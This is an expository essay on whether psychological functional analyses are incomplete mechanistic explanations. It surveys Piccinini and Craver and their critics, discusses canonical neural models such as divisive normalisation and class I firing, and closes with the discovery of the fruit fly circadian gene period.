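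In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis (2013) says that Piccinini and Craver let psychologists choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to run and which concepts to use. But they reject the idea that findings about the brain place no direct limits on psychological models, or the other way round.

### Piccinini and Craver's argument

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

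1. Functions constrain the structures that can perform them, and structures constrain the functions they can perform.
2. A simpler capacity helps to explain a larger one only if particular components, or a particular arrangement of components, have it.
3. So anyone who explains a capacity by functional analysis assumes that such components exist, even if she leaves out their structure.
4. An account of a mechanism that leaves out relevant structure is a mechanism sketch.

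Therefore, any functional analysis that explains a capacity is a mechanism sketch. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis, so their explanations are incomplete mechanistic ones.

To illustrate the first step, Povich uses a model with one box for beliefs and another for desires. Any structure that implements these boxes must distinguish the two kinds of representation and transform each in the right way, because a woman who believes it is raining will behave differently from one who wants it to rain. This requirement rules out many structures. Structure also constrains function, since tissue that cannot retain anything cannot be a memory store.

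The second step depends on the difference between a real division of a capacity and an arbitrary one. An arbitrary division might split the capacity to answer a question about lunch into the capacities to do the first half and the second half. The two add up to the whole, but nobody would learn anything from the division. Piccinini and Craver think a division is real only if something in the system has the simpler capacities. Cummins's test for an interesting analysis would also exclude the division into halves, but an analysis can pass that test and still be false.

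### The three forms of analysis, with one filled in

Piccinini and Craver argue this separately for task analysis, box-and-arrow models and analysis by internal states. Face recognition can illustrate all three.

A task analysis accounts for a woman's ability to recognise a colleague by her abilities to see the features of a face, compare them with faces she remembers, and tell whether they match. These are capacities of the whole woman. Piccinini and Craver hold that each capacity must belong to particular components or an arrangement of them, and that otherwise the analysis is "no explanation at all".

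A box-and-arrow model would have separate boxes for storing and comparing faces. Piccinini and Craver object that a psychologist who accepts any model that fits the behaviour will end up with a worse description than a psychologist who also has to find structures that correspond to the boxes.

An analysis by internal states might refer to the woman's belief that the face is her colleague's. Those who see functional models as unfinished mechanistic models argue that such states must be states of the system's components. A psychologist who makes no commitment about how the components behave cannot tell an explanation from a model that merely predicts.

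A neuroscientist would fill in the box-and-arrow model by looking for the brain structures that correspond to its boxes. In an example from Bantegnie's *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* (2022), the store of familiar faces might be part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. The neuroscientist would also need to find out what makes the comparison, which nerve fibres carry the information that the arrows stand for, and when each operation happens. If this succeeded, the boxes and arrows would stay the same, and each would correspond to something in the brain. If the neuroscientist found that nothing in the brain separates storing from comparing, Piccinini and Craver would want the psychologist to merge the two boxes.

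### Whether constraint is enough

The philosopher David Barrett objected in 2014 that one science can constrain another without absorbing it. If geologists discover that an island split from the mainland 20,000 years ago, biologists' account of how the island's species evolved has to fit that date, but it is still an evolutionary explanation rather than a geological one.

Povich offers a way to reply. A constraint on a mechanism gives information about it, and on the representation-of account, a mechanistic explanation only has to give relevant information about a mechanism. But by that standard a forgetting curve would also be a mechanistic explanation, since it constrains the memory mechanism to lose information at the rate the curve shows, and mechanists regard such a curve as a mere description. A box-and-arrow model differs from the curve in that its boxes are supposed to correspond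 to components, so the second step of the argument matters much more than the first.

Barrett grants that a functional analysis involves some commitment to parts. On Cummins's assembly line, for example, each task has a place where somebody or something does it. But Barrett thinks a mechanistic explanation requires far more detail about the parts and their interactions. If mechanists require only this minimal commitment, everyone is a mechanist, and the claim that functional analyses are mechanistic is no longer substantial.

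Povich answers that even a broad notion of mechanism excludes aggregates, and that it can take work to show how a particular model gives information about a mechanism. He draws a comparison with the view that an explanation is causal if it gives information about an event's causes. On that view, it is not trivial to show how an explanation that mentions something with no effects of its own can still be causal, even if it seems trivial that science provides causal explanations. This is a fair defence of studying individual models, but it does little to support the general thesis, because a psychologist could accept that the boxes in her model correspond to something in the brain without changing how she works.

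Barrett also takes Piccinini and Craver to claim that nobody has good enough reason to accept a functional analysis without evidence from neuroscience. He considers a harder version of Cummins's two multiplying machines. Suppose a machine multiplies by the school method, but also works out how long repeated addition would take and delays its answer to match. Its timings would wrongly suggest that it uses repeated addition. Barrett points out that a researcher might still find a task that disrupts the delay, and that people would in any case have good reason to prefer a simpler account to such a contrived one. Townsend's experiments on serial and parallel search support him, so the claim that only evidence about the brain can decide between functional models is too strong.

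### Shapiro's question about memory search

Sternberg found that response times rose with the length of the list at nearly the same rate whether or not the test digit was on it. In *Mechanism or Bust?*, Shapiro (2017) uses this result against Piccinini and Craver. The answer to why the two rates are nearly equal is that people search the whole list even after a match. This answer doesn't refer to any part of the brain, and it is hard to see how adding one would improve it. The same answer holds for the parallel model that mimicked Sternberg's results.

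A commenter on Piccinini's blog post made a similar point about task analysis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits and, according to the commenter, could predict people's behaviour with about 90 per cent accuracy. The commenter thought it would be a striking accident if a model that explained nothing did so well on such a complex task, although it could explain only the steps, their order and the result.

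Rumana accepts Shapiro's point but thinks it has limited scope, because it concerns a contrastive question, one that asks why one thing happened rather than another. The poison in Socrates' drink explains why he died rather than lived, but an explanation of the whole event of his death would have to include everything that made a difference to it. Rumana concedes that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for contrastive questions. She concedes the same for general explanations of a type of behaviour, since different people might have the same functional organisation but different structures. She thinks the argument still works for the full explanation of a single piece of behaviour, such as one student pulling a lever on one trial. That explanation must include any part of the student that made a difference, so it is incomplete if it leaves out structure.

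A drawback of this defence is that psychologists seldom try to explain a single response in full. Sternberg averaged over many trials and several students, and Rumana notes that this standard is too demanding for scientists with limited resources. But the standard does match how some mechanists talk. She quotes Craver and Kaplan, who wrote in 2020 that a term like "working memory" is shorthand for a host of features, and that explaining working memory means explaining each of them. On this view, a functional model can completely answer one question about memory search and still be a very incomplete account of memory search as a whole.

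### What psychologists do and what they ought to do

Critics such as Barrett and Shapiro have argued that functional analyses do explain. Bantegnie thinks that they, like Piccinini and Craver, have argued about the wrong thing, because whether functional analyses are mechanism sketches depends on what psychologists are doing. Piccinini and Craver argue that an analysis without neural support fails to explain. This shows at most that psychologists ought to produce mechanism sketches, not that they already do.

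Bantegnie reaches this conclusion by asking what makes something a sketch. If a sketch must contain some terms for parts of the brain as well as gaps, then a model made up only of functional boxes is not a sketch, and the thesis is false. Bantegnie therefore takes the thesis to be about psychologists' intentions. On this reading, a psychologist who writes "store" in a box is producing a mechanism sketch if she means the word to refer to some neural structure, even if she doesn't know which. Testing the thesis would require studying psychologists' work, and Bantegnie suggests checking whether they have replaced functional terms with neural ones over time.

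Bantegnie considers the reply that functional analyses explain, and that the best explanation of their success is that they are mechanism sketches. He answers that Piccinini and Craver can't mean this, since they say a task analysis is either an incomplete mechanistic explanation or no explanation at all. He adds that the reply wouldn't establish their conclusion anyway, because it shows only that the functional analyses that explain are sketches, and some functional analyses obviously don't explain.

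A better reply is that the modeler's intentions may not matter. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations turned out to contain some information about ion channels, although their papers never mention the channels. A psychologist's model could also describe a mechanism correctly in outline, whatever she intended. The thesis is then a claim about models and brains that one has to check for each model, so Piccinini and Craver cannot establish it for all functional models by arguing about what a good explanation needs.

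### When psychology and neuroscience divide things differently

Stinson compared how psychologists' models of attention and neuroscientists' models of the sodium channel developed. Both kinds of model include things called filters and channels. Neuroscientists began with little more than a labelled placeholder for the channel's gate. They then proposed about a dozen ways a gate could work, such as swinging, twisting or pinching shut, before they identified the ball-and-chain mechanism. In doing so, they filled in a mechanism sketch much as Piccinini and Craver would expect.

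Models of attention developed differently. In 1958 Donald Broadbent wanted to explain how people who hear a different message in each ear can follow one and ignore the other. He proposed a short-term store followed by a filter, which lets only the selected message through to a channel of limited capacity. People sometimes notice their own name in a message they are ignoring, so in 1960 Anne Treisman changed the filter to one that weakens the other messages without blocking them. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider added a distinction between automatic and controlled processing, because people do worse at some tasks, but not others, when they combine them with another task. These changes improved the models' account of how information flows, but in all this time nobody proposed a physical structure for the filter.

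Stinson concludes that such models are not even rough descriptions of mechanisms. An arrow in Broadbent's diagram shows where information goes next, while an arrow in a diagram of a mechanism stands for an activity, so adding detail to one kind of diagram does not turn it into the other.

The history is less damaging to Piccinini and Craver than the contrast suggests. Broadbent had few ways to study the human brain, and he wrote that he had chosen his terms so that researchers could connect them with physiology later. In 2003 Schneider and Jason Chein used brain imaging to match a descendant of the model to brain regions. Stinson is wary of such matches because almost any two tasks will produce some difference in brain activity, and a more active region may not be doing what the box describes. But Broadbent seems to have had the kind of intention that Bantegnie asks about, though he used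 no neural terms.

Memory is a harder case for the view that functional models are unfinished mechanistic models. Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Surgery that removed much of H.M.'s hippocampus damaged his memory, so researchers looked there for structures that perform each of these functions, and mostly did not find them. Recordings from rats instead revealed cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Later studies suggested that encoding and retrieval are not clearly separate in the brain, and that short-term and long-term memory use some of the same areas. Piccinini and Craver hold that if neuroscientists have to merge or split such capacities, psychologists must change their analysis. Psychologists have largely kept the three-part division, because it still fits their experiments and helps in practice. Clinicians, for instance, use it to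 work out how patients can remember more of the advice they receive. Stinson thinks psychologists are entitled to keep it, because their models and neuroscientists' models may divide the system differently and still both describe something real.

The findings on memory may not force a choice. A cook can measure flour and stir batter with the same hands, but these are two steps. Likewise, cells that help with both encoding and retrieval may do different things each time. Piccinini and Craver could accept this, since they allow a capacity to belong to an arrangement of components. But then overturning a functional analysis takes very strong evidence from the brain, and psychologists have more independence than the word "sketch" suggests. If researchers did find that nothing in a person, in any arrangement, encodes without also retrieving, then a model that treats the two as separate processes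 would be false, however useful it was to clinicians.

Stinson still gives mechanisms a role by proposing that there are generic mechanisms. Each is a type of mechanism, and all its instances share its causal powers. One could then explain a bottleneck in the flow of information by the general features of systems that pass information along, without identifying the particular cells involved.

### Povich's subset account

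Povich uses an account of realisation, the relation between a function and the structure that performs it, to defend the idea that functional analyses are partial descriptions of mechanisms. Suppose that part of the fusiform face area retains traces of familiar faces and sends a signal when a new face matches one of them. It also consists of certain types of cell, communicates using certain chemicals and lies in a certain place. A psychologist who speaks of a "store of familiar faces" picks out only the first two of these five properties, while a neuroscientist with a full description picks out all of them.

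On the subset account, the properties that a functional concept picks out are always a subset of those that a structural description of the same thing picks out. The store is nothing over and above the piece of brain. The psychologist's description is elliptical in that it includes only part of the neuroscientist's.

Povich uses this to answer an objection from Weiskopf. If a functional model needs details from a lower level to be complete, then the lower-level model needs details from the level below it, and so on, so no explanation is ever complete. Povich replies that someone who identifies the store with part of the fusiform face area has named more properties of the same component, but has not gone down a level. Going down a level would require explaining how the component stores faces, for example by changes in the connections between its cells.

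A partial description can contain everything relevant to a given question, as in Shapiro's example. Povich accepts that some functional analyses may be complete mechanism schemas, which omit only irrelevant details, and that Piccinini and Craver were therefore wrong to call all functional analyses sketches. He adds that mechanists can still say more structural detail would let us answer more what-if questions. For example, someone who knows where the face store is can predict which injuries will damage it.

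Barberis had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Making a model more precise often requires making it less general. If mechanists value generality, then a psychologist may reasonably leave out structural detail so that her model covers more cases, and the omission does not make the model defective. If they do not value it, then functional and mechanistic modellers have different aims, and functional analysis is not a kind of mechanistic explanation. Mechanists already accept schemas like "DNA → RNA → protein", so they seem committed to valuing generality. They can then still claim that functional models describe mechanisms, but not that those models are always unfinished.

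### Rumana's account of tasks

Rumana rebuilds the argument with weaker assumptions. Two explanations are of the same kind if they describe the same kind of dependence. Functional and mechanistic explanations of a single response both describe how it depends on what happens in parts of the person, although the functional one does not name the parts. So they are of the same kind. She thinks this argument survives the usual objections. She also thinks someone who wants to resist it should look for something in functional analysis that lies outside the person's mechanism, and she proposes the task.

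Sternberg's students almost always pulled the right lever, which can't be a coincidence. Rumana argues that a functional analysis explains how they managed to be right, and to do this it has to relate what happens in a student to what makes an answer correct. In simplified form, she matches the two like this:

| What makes an answer correct | What happens in the student |
|---|---|
| Marks form digits | She takes in the marks |
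| The digits stand for numbers | She represents the numbers |
| The test number is on the list or it is not | She identifies whether it is on the list |
| This settles which lever stands for a true statement | She reaches a verdict |
| Pulling that lever is correct | She pulls a lever |

Unlike the facts on the left, the events on the right cause one another. A mark does not cause anything by standing for the number 8. Rumana says that each step on the right "registers" the fact beside it. She does not fully explain registration, but suggests that the task sets conditions that the student's mechanism as a whole must meet, and that a part registers a fact if it meets the condition the fact imposes.

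Whether this separates functional from mechanistic explanation depends on what tasks are. If facts about correctness hold independently of the mechanism that performs the task, then a functional analysis relates the mechanism to something outside it. A mechanistic explanation does not do this, so the two are different kinds of explanation. But some philosophers who are suspicious of abstract things, such as numbers and standards of correctness, might define a correct response as the one a mechanism in fact produces, or the one it evolved to produce. The task would then add nothing beyond the mechanism, and Piccinini and Craver's conclusion would stand. Rumana thinks tasks are independent of mechanisms, but she argues only that the dispute depends on whether they are.

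Her view of tasks is plausible for experiments. If Sternberg had told the students to swap the levers, the correct response would have changed at once, even for a student who wasn't listening and whose brain went on working as before. However, a mechanist could accept this and still regard the right-hand column as a mechanism sketch, because it doesn't identify what in the student takes in the marks or reaches the verdict. Psychologists also often want to explain things other than correct answers. The task determined which lever Sternberg's students should pull, but not how much longer they would take for each extra digit.

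## Can a model explain by leaving the parts out?

Filling the gaps in a mechanism sketch improves it. Defenders of functional models deny that missing parts are always a gap. If a phenomenon would be the same whatever the parts were, a model can omit them without losing anything relevant, and adding them may hide what the phenomenon depends on.

### Multiple realisation and the example of jade

The oldest argument for this view is Fodor's argument from multiple realisation. The idea is that one psychological generalisation may hold for physically different systems. The differences can be ordinary. For example, Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, considers two ways a system could treat beliefs differently from desires. It could keep them in separate stores, or keep them all in one store and tag each as a belief or a desire.

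Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions, though people once took them to be one. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all of them happen to be jadeite, her results give her no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. Kim argued that a mental state with several physical bases would be like jade. If pain has one basis in people and another in octopuses, findings about human pain may not carry over to octopuses, and psychology would break up into a separate science for each basis.

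Lawrence Shapiro made a similar argument in 2000. He argued that if two systems share the properties that matter, they are not really different realisations, and if they don't, the only generalisations that cover both will be dull ones, such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Colin Klein added in 2008 that almost nothing researchers know about brittle steel is also true of brittle glass. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, answers both with the example of addition. A pocket calculator and a human brain almost certainly add in different ways, but anyone who knows that both can add can predict their answers to an enormous number of problems. So a generalisation that covers both can be informative without depending on how either one is built.

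This answer works well for addition, which people understood long before anyone built a calculator. Finding out whether human and octopus memory have as much in common would take experiments on both. But Kim's argument threatens only laws that are meant to hold across species. ALCOVE and the working memory model are about people, so they could explain what people do even if no other creature had the same organisation.

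### Cognitive models and real causes

Multiple realisation shows at most that psychologists may divide the mind in their own way, which Weiskopf calls taxonomic autonomy. He separates this from explanatory autonomy, the claim that a cognitive model can be an adequate explanation by itself. He defends explanatory autonomy by arguing that good cognitive models pass the same tests as good mechanistic ones, because they can be used to answer what-if questions and they pick out real causes.

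His main example is the part of the working memory model that deals with speech-based information, known as the phonological loop. It consists of a short-term store and a rehearsal process. Rehearsal refreshes the store by silent speech, and it also converts printed words into a sound-based form so that they can enter the store. Psychologists have found several ways to interfere with the loop:

- People find it harder to recall "man, cat, map, cab, can" in order than five words that sound different. Similarity of meaning makes no such difference.
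- Repeating a word aloud while remembering a list makes recall much worse, as one would expect if it keeps the rehearsal process busy. With printed words, it also removes the effect of similar sounds, because the words no longer enter the store as sounds.
- Hearing speech in an unfamiliar language makes it harder to remember printed digits than hearing white noise does. This suggests that speech enters the store whether or not the person wants it to.

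Weiskopf concludes that the loop is what the philosopher John Campbell calls a control variable, which people can change systematically, with large and specific effects on the outcome. He also argues that the elements of cognitive models can pass Craver's four tests for real parts. Attention in ALCOVE, for example, affects how people categorise things, how similar they judge them to be, and which features they get wrong. Experimenters can also shift it by rewarding correct answers.

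The experiments on the loop show that the model is good at predicting what would happen if the task were changed. They are weaker evidence that the loop is a single real thing. An experimenter who changes the sound of the words changes the input to the system, and this counts as changing the contents of a store only if we assume the model. As with Sternberg's straight line, a system organised differently might produce the same results. Weiskopf, who does not endorse the working memory model, argues that if people's memory is organised as the model describes, the model explains these effects without any information about neurons.

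He also thinks that parts need not have a location to have effects. Central banks influence how much commercial banks lend by setting the rate at which those banks can borrow. An economist can explain this, and predict what a higher rate would do, without locating the money market. A mechanist with a broad notion of parts could reply that the banks are still parts of a mechanism, but Weiskopf shares Silberstein's worry that so broad a notion excludes very little.

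A cognitive model can include something that its makers know does not exist. In 1992 John Hummel and Irving Biederman published a model of how people recognise objects. It represents each object as an arrangement of simple solids such as blocks, cylinders and cones. Like people, the model recognises an object almost as well when its image moves or changes size, but does worse when the image is rotated. To keep track of which features belong to the same solid, the model makes the cells that represent them fire at the same time, using links that work at infinite speed, which no nerve fibre could do. Weiskopf defends the links by arguing that distant groups of neurons do synchronise somehow, and that the links represent this.

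That seems a reasonable defence of the model as an account of how people group features. But because the links are fictional, nobody could use them to work out how recognition would suffer if synchrony took time to spread or failed between two distant regions.

### Whether an explanation has to go down a level

Mechanists may still say that a cognitive model is incomplete until someone explains how its elements work. Weiskopf answers by distinguishing two ways to improve a model. Researchers can stay at the same level and replace a vague box with an account of what information it holds and what steps it carries out. He sees no reason psychologists could not do this fully in their own terms. Researchers can also go down a level and explain how a component works by describing its parts.

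Explaining something at a lower level usually answers a new question. A biologist who wants to explain how certain signalling molecules reach the end of a nerve cell may need to mention ribosomes, because ribosomes make those molecules. She does not need to explain how ribosomes work unless she also wants to know, for example, how quickly the cell can replace the molecules it has used. Weiskopf therefore objects that if every explanation needed an account of the level below, no explanation in neuroscience or psychology would ever be complete.

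Povich replies that naming what fills a role does not take us down a level. This meets the objection, since a mechanist can ask what fills each role and then stop. But it does not show that what fills a role always belongs in the explanation. For example, knowing where the phonological loop is in the brain would not help explain why words that sound alike are hard to recall.

Piccinini and Craver also object that a psychologist who doesn't care how a model is implemented has to accept that explanation ends with that model. Weiskopf answers that an explanation can be sufficient without being the last one, and that how neurons carry out rehearsal is a good but separate question. He also allows evidence from the brain to help decide between cognitive models. A brain scan could give a psychologist a reason to prefer one model without becoming part of that model.

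### Explaining a capacity by the function it computes

Some models leave out even the simpler capacities and say only what mathematical function a system computes. Egan calls this function-theoretic explanation, and her most detailed example is how people hold their eyes still. Between quick eye movements, people can keep their eyes at any position for 20 seconds or more, even in complete darkness. Since they have nothing to look at, the brain seems to keep a record of where the eyes are pointing. In the 1990s Sebastian Seung modelled a network in the brainstem that keeps this record by integration, which means adding up the eyes' velocity over time:

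E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

Here E is the position of the eyes and v is their velocity. If the eyes start straight ahead, move right at 300 degrees per second for 0.04 seconds, and then move left at 150 degrees per second for 0.02 seconds, they end up 12 − 3 = 9 degrees to the right. While the velocity is zero, the total stays at 9, and a second network uses it to keep the eye muscles at the right tension.

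An explanation of this kind also has to show why computing the function helps in people's normal surroundings. In 1979 Shimon Ullman proposed that the visual system can work out the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it, by computing the only rigid shape that fits all three views. This works only because most objects around us keep their shape when they move.

Egan argues that the eye-position model fails Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement. Every unit in Seung's network is connected to every other, and any of them can receive the velocity signal. Only the state of the whole network represents an eye position, so no component of the network does, whether a single unit or a group of units.

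A mechanist could point out that 3M also mentions properties and organisational features, and that the state of the network is surely a property of the mechanism. Egan replies that, on this loose reading, 3M requires only that something in the brain carries out the computation, which nobody denies. This is a good objection to the wording of 3M but a weaker one to the idea behind it. The network holds a position because of how its units interact, and Egan accepts that an account of this would be mechanistic in an intuitive sense.

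The function-theoretic model specifies what the system computes and explains why computing it enables people to hold their eyes still. It also gives a standard for mistakes. If someone who has been drinking reaches past her cup, we can say that her brain miscalculated the distance from her hand to the cup. A purely physical description of her neurons would include what happened but not that the result was wrong. The model leaves out how the connections keep the network's activity steady and what would happen if a tenth of the cells died. Egan herself insists that a full explanation of a cognitive capacity requires an account of the neural mechanism.

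She denies, though, that such models merely describe behaviour. The planets move according to Kepler's laws without computing them. Saying that the brain computes an integral means that its physical states correspond to velocities and positions, and that the states for velocities cause the right states for positions. This claim could be false even if the formula fitted every eye movement. So this kind of explanation depends on a fact about the brain, but it doesn't require the brain to have one part for each variable.

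### Normalisation: one equation for many circuits

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends another kind of explanation that leaves out the parts. It concerns what Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call canonical neural computations, standard operations that nervous systems use again and again for different purposes. Their main example is divisive normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by a total that includes the inputs to other cells:

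Rⱼ = γ × Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Rⱼ is the response of cell j, and Dⱼ is the input that drives it. The sum covers a pool of cells that includes cell j. The constant γ sets the highest possible response, while σ and n determine how the response grows with the input.

Suppose γ is 100 impulses per second, σ is 10 and n is 2. A small patch of stripes gives a cell in the visual cortex an input of 20. If nothing drives the other cells, the response is 100 × 400 / (100 + 400), or 80 impulses per second. Suppose more stripes then appear around the patch and give two neighbouring cells inputs of 10 and 20. The denominator rises to 100 + 400 + 100 + 400 = 1,000, so the cell's response halves to 40 even though its own input hasn't changed.

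Carandini and Heeger report that equations of this form fit responses in the retina, the visual cortex of mammals and the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes smell. These circuits do not all carry out the division in the same way. In the fly, inhibitory cells reduce the transmitter that incoming fibres release, but researchers have proposed several other processes for the visual cortex. Chirimuuta concludes that examining these processes does little to explain why the computation is so common.

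She thinks the explanation is often efficient coding, meaning that the computation helps cells transmit information economically. A high-contrast scene, for instance, increases the input to many cells at once. Without normalisation, each cell would largely repeat its neighbours' signals, and many would fire near their maximum rate. Dividing by the total removes much of this repetition and leaves the cells more room to signal differences.

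Efficient coding can explain why such different circuits all do the same thing. It cannot identify which process does the dividing in a given circuit, or predict whether a particular drug would stop it. It also needs its own evidence, because showing that normalisation would be useful does not show that circuits have it for that reason. Chirimuuta compares efficient coding explanations with evolutionary and optimality explanations in biology, which have the same difficulty.

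### How different neurons start to fire in the same way

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, uses an example in which mathematicians have proved that the details can be left out. In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single nerve cells from crabs and sorted them by how they responded. The cells he called class I fire very slowly when the current is barely strong enough to make them fire, and speed up smoothly as it increases. Class II cells start at a higher rate, which changes little with more current.

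Neuroscientists have since found class I cells in rats, in crustaceans and throughout the mammalian cortex. Their membranes differ a great deal. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single cell typically has over a dozen kinds of channel. So why do these cells all start firing in the same way?

To answer this, researchers take detailed equations for a cell, similar to Hodgkin and Huxley's, and simplify them. Some variables change so fast that one can replace them with the values they quickly settle at. What remains can be pictured as a loop, on which the cell goes from rest past a threshold to an impulse and back to rest. In class I cells, the resting state and the threshold are both on this loop. As the current increases, they move closer together, meet and disappear. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that any model that behaves like this can be transformed,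 near the point where they meet, into a single equation, called the canonical model:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) × r

The angle θ is the cell's position on the loop, and θ′ is how fast that position changes. The input r is zero at the point where steady firing begins. If r is negative, θ′ is zero at two positions, the resting state and the threshold, and an undisturbed cell stays at rest. If r is positive, θ′ is always above zero, so the cell keeps circling the loop and fires once per lap.

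The equation implies that each trip round the loop takes π/√r units of time, so the firing rate is √r/π. This is about 0.032 when r is 0.01 and 0.064 when r is 0.04. As r approaches zero, so does the rate, which is the slow start that defines class I cells.

Ross uses the philosopher Robert Batterman's distinction between asking why something happens in one system and asking why it happens in many different ones. To explain why one rat neuron fires as it does, a neuroscientist would describe its channels. But that description would not explain why a crab neuron with different channels fires the same way. Kaplan and Craver had written that finding a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon" that researchers started with. Ross replies that in this case the shared pattern is the phenomenon to be explained.

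She concedes that the equation on its own might only describe how class I cells behave. In her view, the explanation is the equation together with the steps that derive it from each detailed model, because those steps show that the differences between the cells do not matter. We cannot work out from the equation or the steps what blocking one kind of channel would do to a particular cell.

### Relevant detail and maximal detail

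Craver and Kaplan replied to critics of this sort in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They argued that mechanists ask for relevant detail, not as much detail as possible. Which details are relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. If the difference between two potassium channels doesn't affect whether a cell starts firing gradually, a model of the gradual start can leave it out without being any worse.

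This answers the complaint that mechanists would have to prefer a list of every channel to the canonical model, but not Ross's other complaint, which is about the kind of detail rather than the amount. In the canonical model, θ is the state of the whole cell and r is an input from outside, so neither stands for a part. Kaplan said in 2011 that a model needs to match the mechanism in only one variable and one causal dependency, but Ross argues that the canonical model does not meet even this requirement.

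Mechanists can still try to accommodate the case by saying that the model gives information about something all these mechanisms share. Povich thinks his earlier reply to Batterman, that the common features of the different systems do the explaining, also works against Ross. This is plausible, because the resting state and the threshold meet on the loop in the same way in every class I cell, and that is a fact about how the cell's processes are organised. But this reply weakens the mechanists' requirement, since a model no longer has to describe parts and only has to give some true information about causal organisation. Weiskopf already demands that of cognitive models.

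Efficient coding is harder to fit into a mechanistic account, because it concerns what normalisation is good for, not what produces it. Mechanists apply 3M only to explanations of how something works on the inside, so they could simply treat efficient coding as another kind of explanation. But then they could not say that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, the claim Ross and Chirimuuta set out to refute.

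The three examples show that how a particular brain or cell does something is not the only question worth asking, but none of them shows that we can answer that question without mentioning the parts. They also set a fairly high standard for models that leave the parts out. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that the differences between channels drop out, whereas psychologists usually just assume that the differences between people's brains do not affect their models. That assumption may often be right, but it needs support, for example from tests of whether people with quite different brains, such as the very old or those who have recovered from a stroke, show the same pattern of effects.

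### Whether there are two kinds of understanding

If these explanations answer different questions, they may also give different kinds of understanding. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld consider this possibility in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, but they use "functional" more narrowly than Cummins did, to refer to purposes. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit closes (a mechanistic explanation) and in order to wake its owner (a functional one). Their evidence therefore bears more directly on efficient coding than on box-and-arrow models.

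In a 2014 experiment by Tania Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne, people read about an invented plant, the narp. A gene gives narps a speckled pattern, which attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Participants explained why narps are speckled, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. They then learned something new about narps, for example that the speckles are high in contrast, and judged whether this would also be true of other speckled plants. Those who had mentioned the butterflies were more likely than the others to extend the new fact to another plant that attracts butterflies, and less likely to extend it to one with the same gene.

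Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld take such findings as good evidence for a weak claim, that mechanistic and functional understanding are about different things. They are more tentative about the strong claim that the two are different kinds of understanding. One argument for it is that someone who knows what an alarm clock is for can judge whether it works well, while someone who knows only what causes what cannot. This resembles Egan's point about mistakes. A second argument is that a person can be satisfied with a functional explanation of the clock without knowing whether it is electronic or pneumatic.

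The first argument does not seem to establish the strong claim. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that statistics supports one sort of inference and geometry another, yet we don't usually say people know them in two different ways. Knowing what a clock ought to do could likewise be ordinary knowledge of one more fact. The second argument shows that functional explanations require less information about causes, but that could also be a difference in what people understand rather than how they understand it.

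It is easy to confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand how devices such as flush toilets and helicopters work. In 2010 Adam Alter and his colleagues found that people overestimate more when they think more abstractly, which goes with paying attention to purposes. People may be mistaking their knowledge of what a device is for, or how to operate it, for knowledge of how it works. These studies were about everyday devices, but a psychologist who has spent years with a good model of what memory does might make the same mistake.

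## How mechanisms are found: the example of the body clock

In 2010 Bechtel and Abrahamsen urged cognitive scientists to look at how biologists had found the mechanism of circadian rhythms, the roughly 24-hour cycles in sleep, body temperature and many other processes that continue even without daylight. *Dynamic Mechanistic Explanations in Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2015) describes how they contrasted two ways of using models. Cognitive scientists tend to propose a mechanism while building a model, and then check whether the model behaves as people do. Biologists more often identify the parts by experiment, and then build a model from those parts alone.

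Biologists studied the circadian clock in six steps: they defined the phenomenon, proposed parts, tested them one by one, located their operations, combined the parts and operations in a model, and placed the mechanism back in its surroundings. Mechanists use "decomposition" for dividing a system into candidate parts and operations, and "localisation" for finding which part does what, where and when. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, add that putting a mechanism back together is often harder than taking it apart.

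### Fixing the phenomenon

Androsthenes, a captain in Alexander the Great's fleet, recorded how the leaves of the tamarind tree moved over a day. He had no way to tell whether the tree was keeping time or just responding to the sun. Biologists did not study such rhythms systematically until the middle of the twentieth century, when they kept organisms in constant darkness or under controlled light.

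They found that the rhythms continue in the dark, usually with a period slightly different from 24 hours. Light or a change of temperature can reset them. The period also stays nearly the same across a wide range of steady temperatures, although most biological processes speed up at higher temperatures. These findings already excluded some mechanisms. An organism that only reacted to sunrise would lose its rhythm in the dark, and one that kept time by an ordinary chain of chemical reactions would have a shorter cycle in summer.

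### Finding a part and testing it

In the early 1970s Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer gave fruit flies a chemical that causes mutations. According to *How Biological Clock Genes Were First Discovered in Fruit Flies*, they examined the activity of 2,000 of the flies' descendants, most of which had normal 24-hour cycles. *Circadian Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster* (Konopka, 1972) describes three kinds of mutant with abnormal cycles: one had a 19-hour period, one had a 28-hour period, and one had no rhythm. The mutations affected both daily activity and the time of day at which adults emerged from their pupae. The mutants kept these traits at temperatures from 18 to 25°C.

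All three mutations were in the same place near the tip of the X chromosome, in a gene that Konopka and Benzer called *period*, or *per*. The flies without a rhythm would have been weak evidence on their own that the gene is involved in timekeeping, since almost any serious damage might stop a clock. A fly that keeps regular time at the wrong speed is much better evidence of this.

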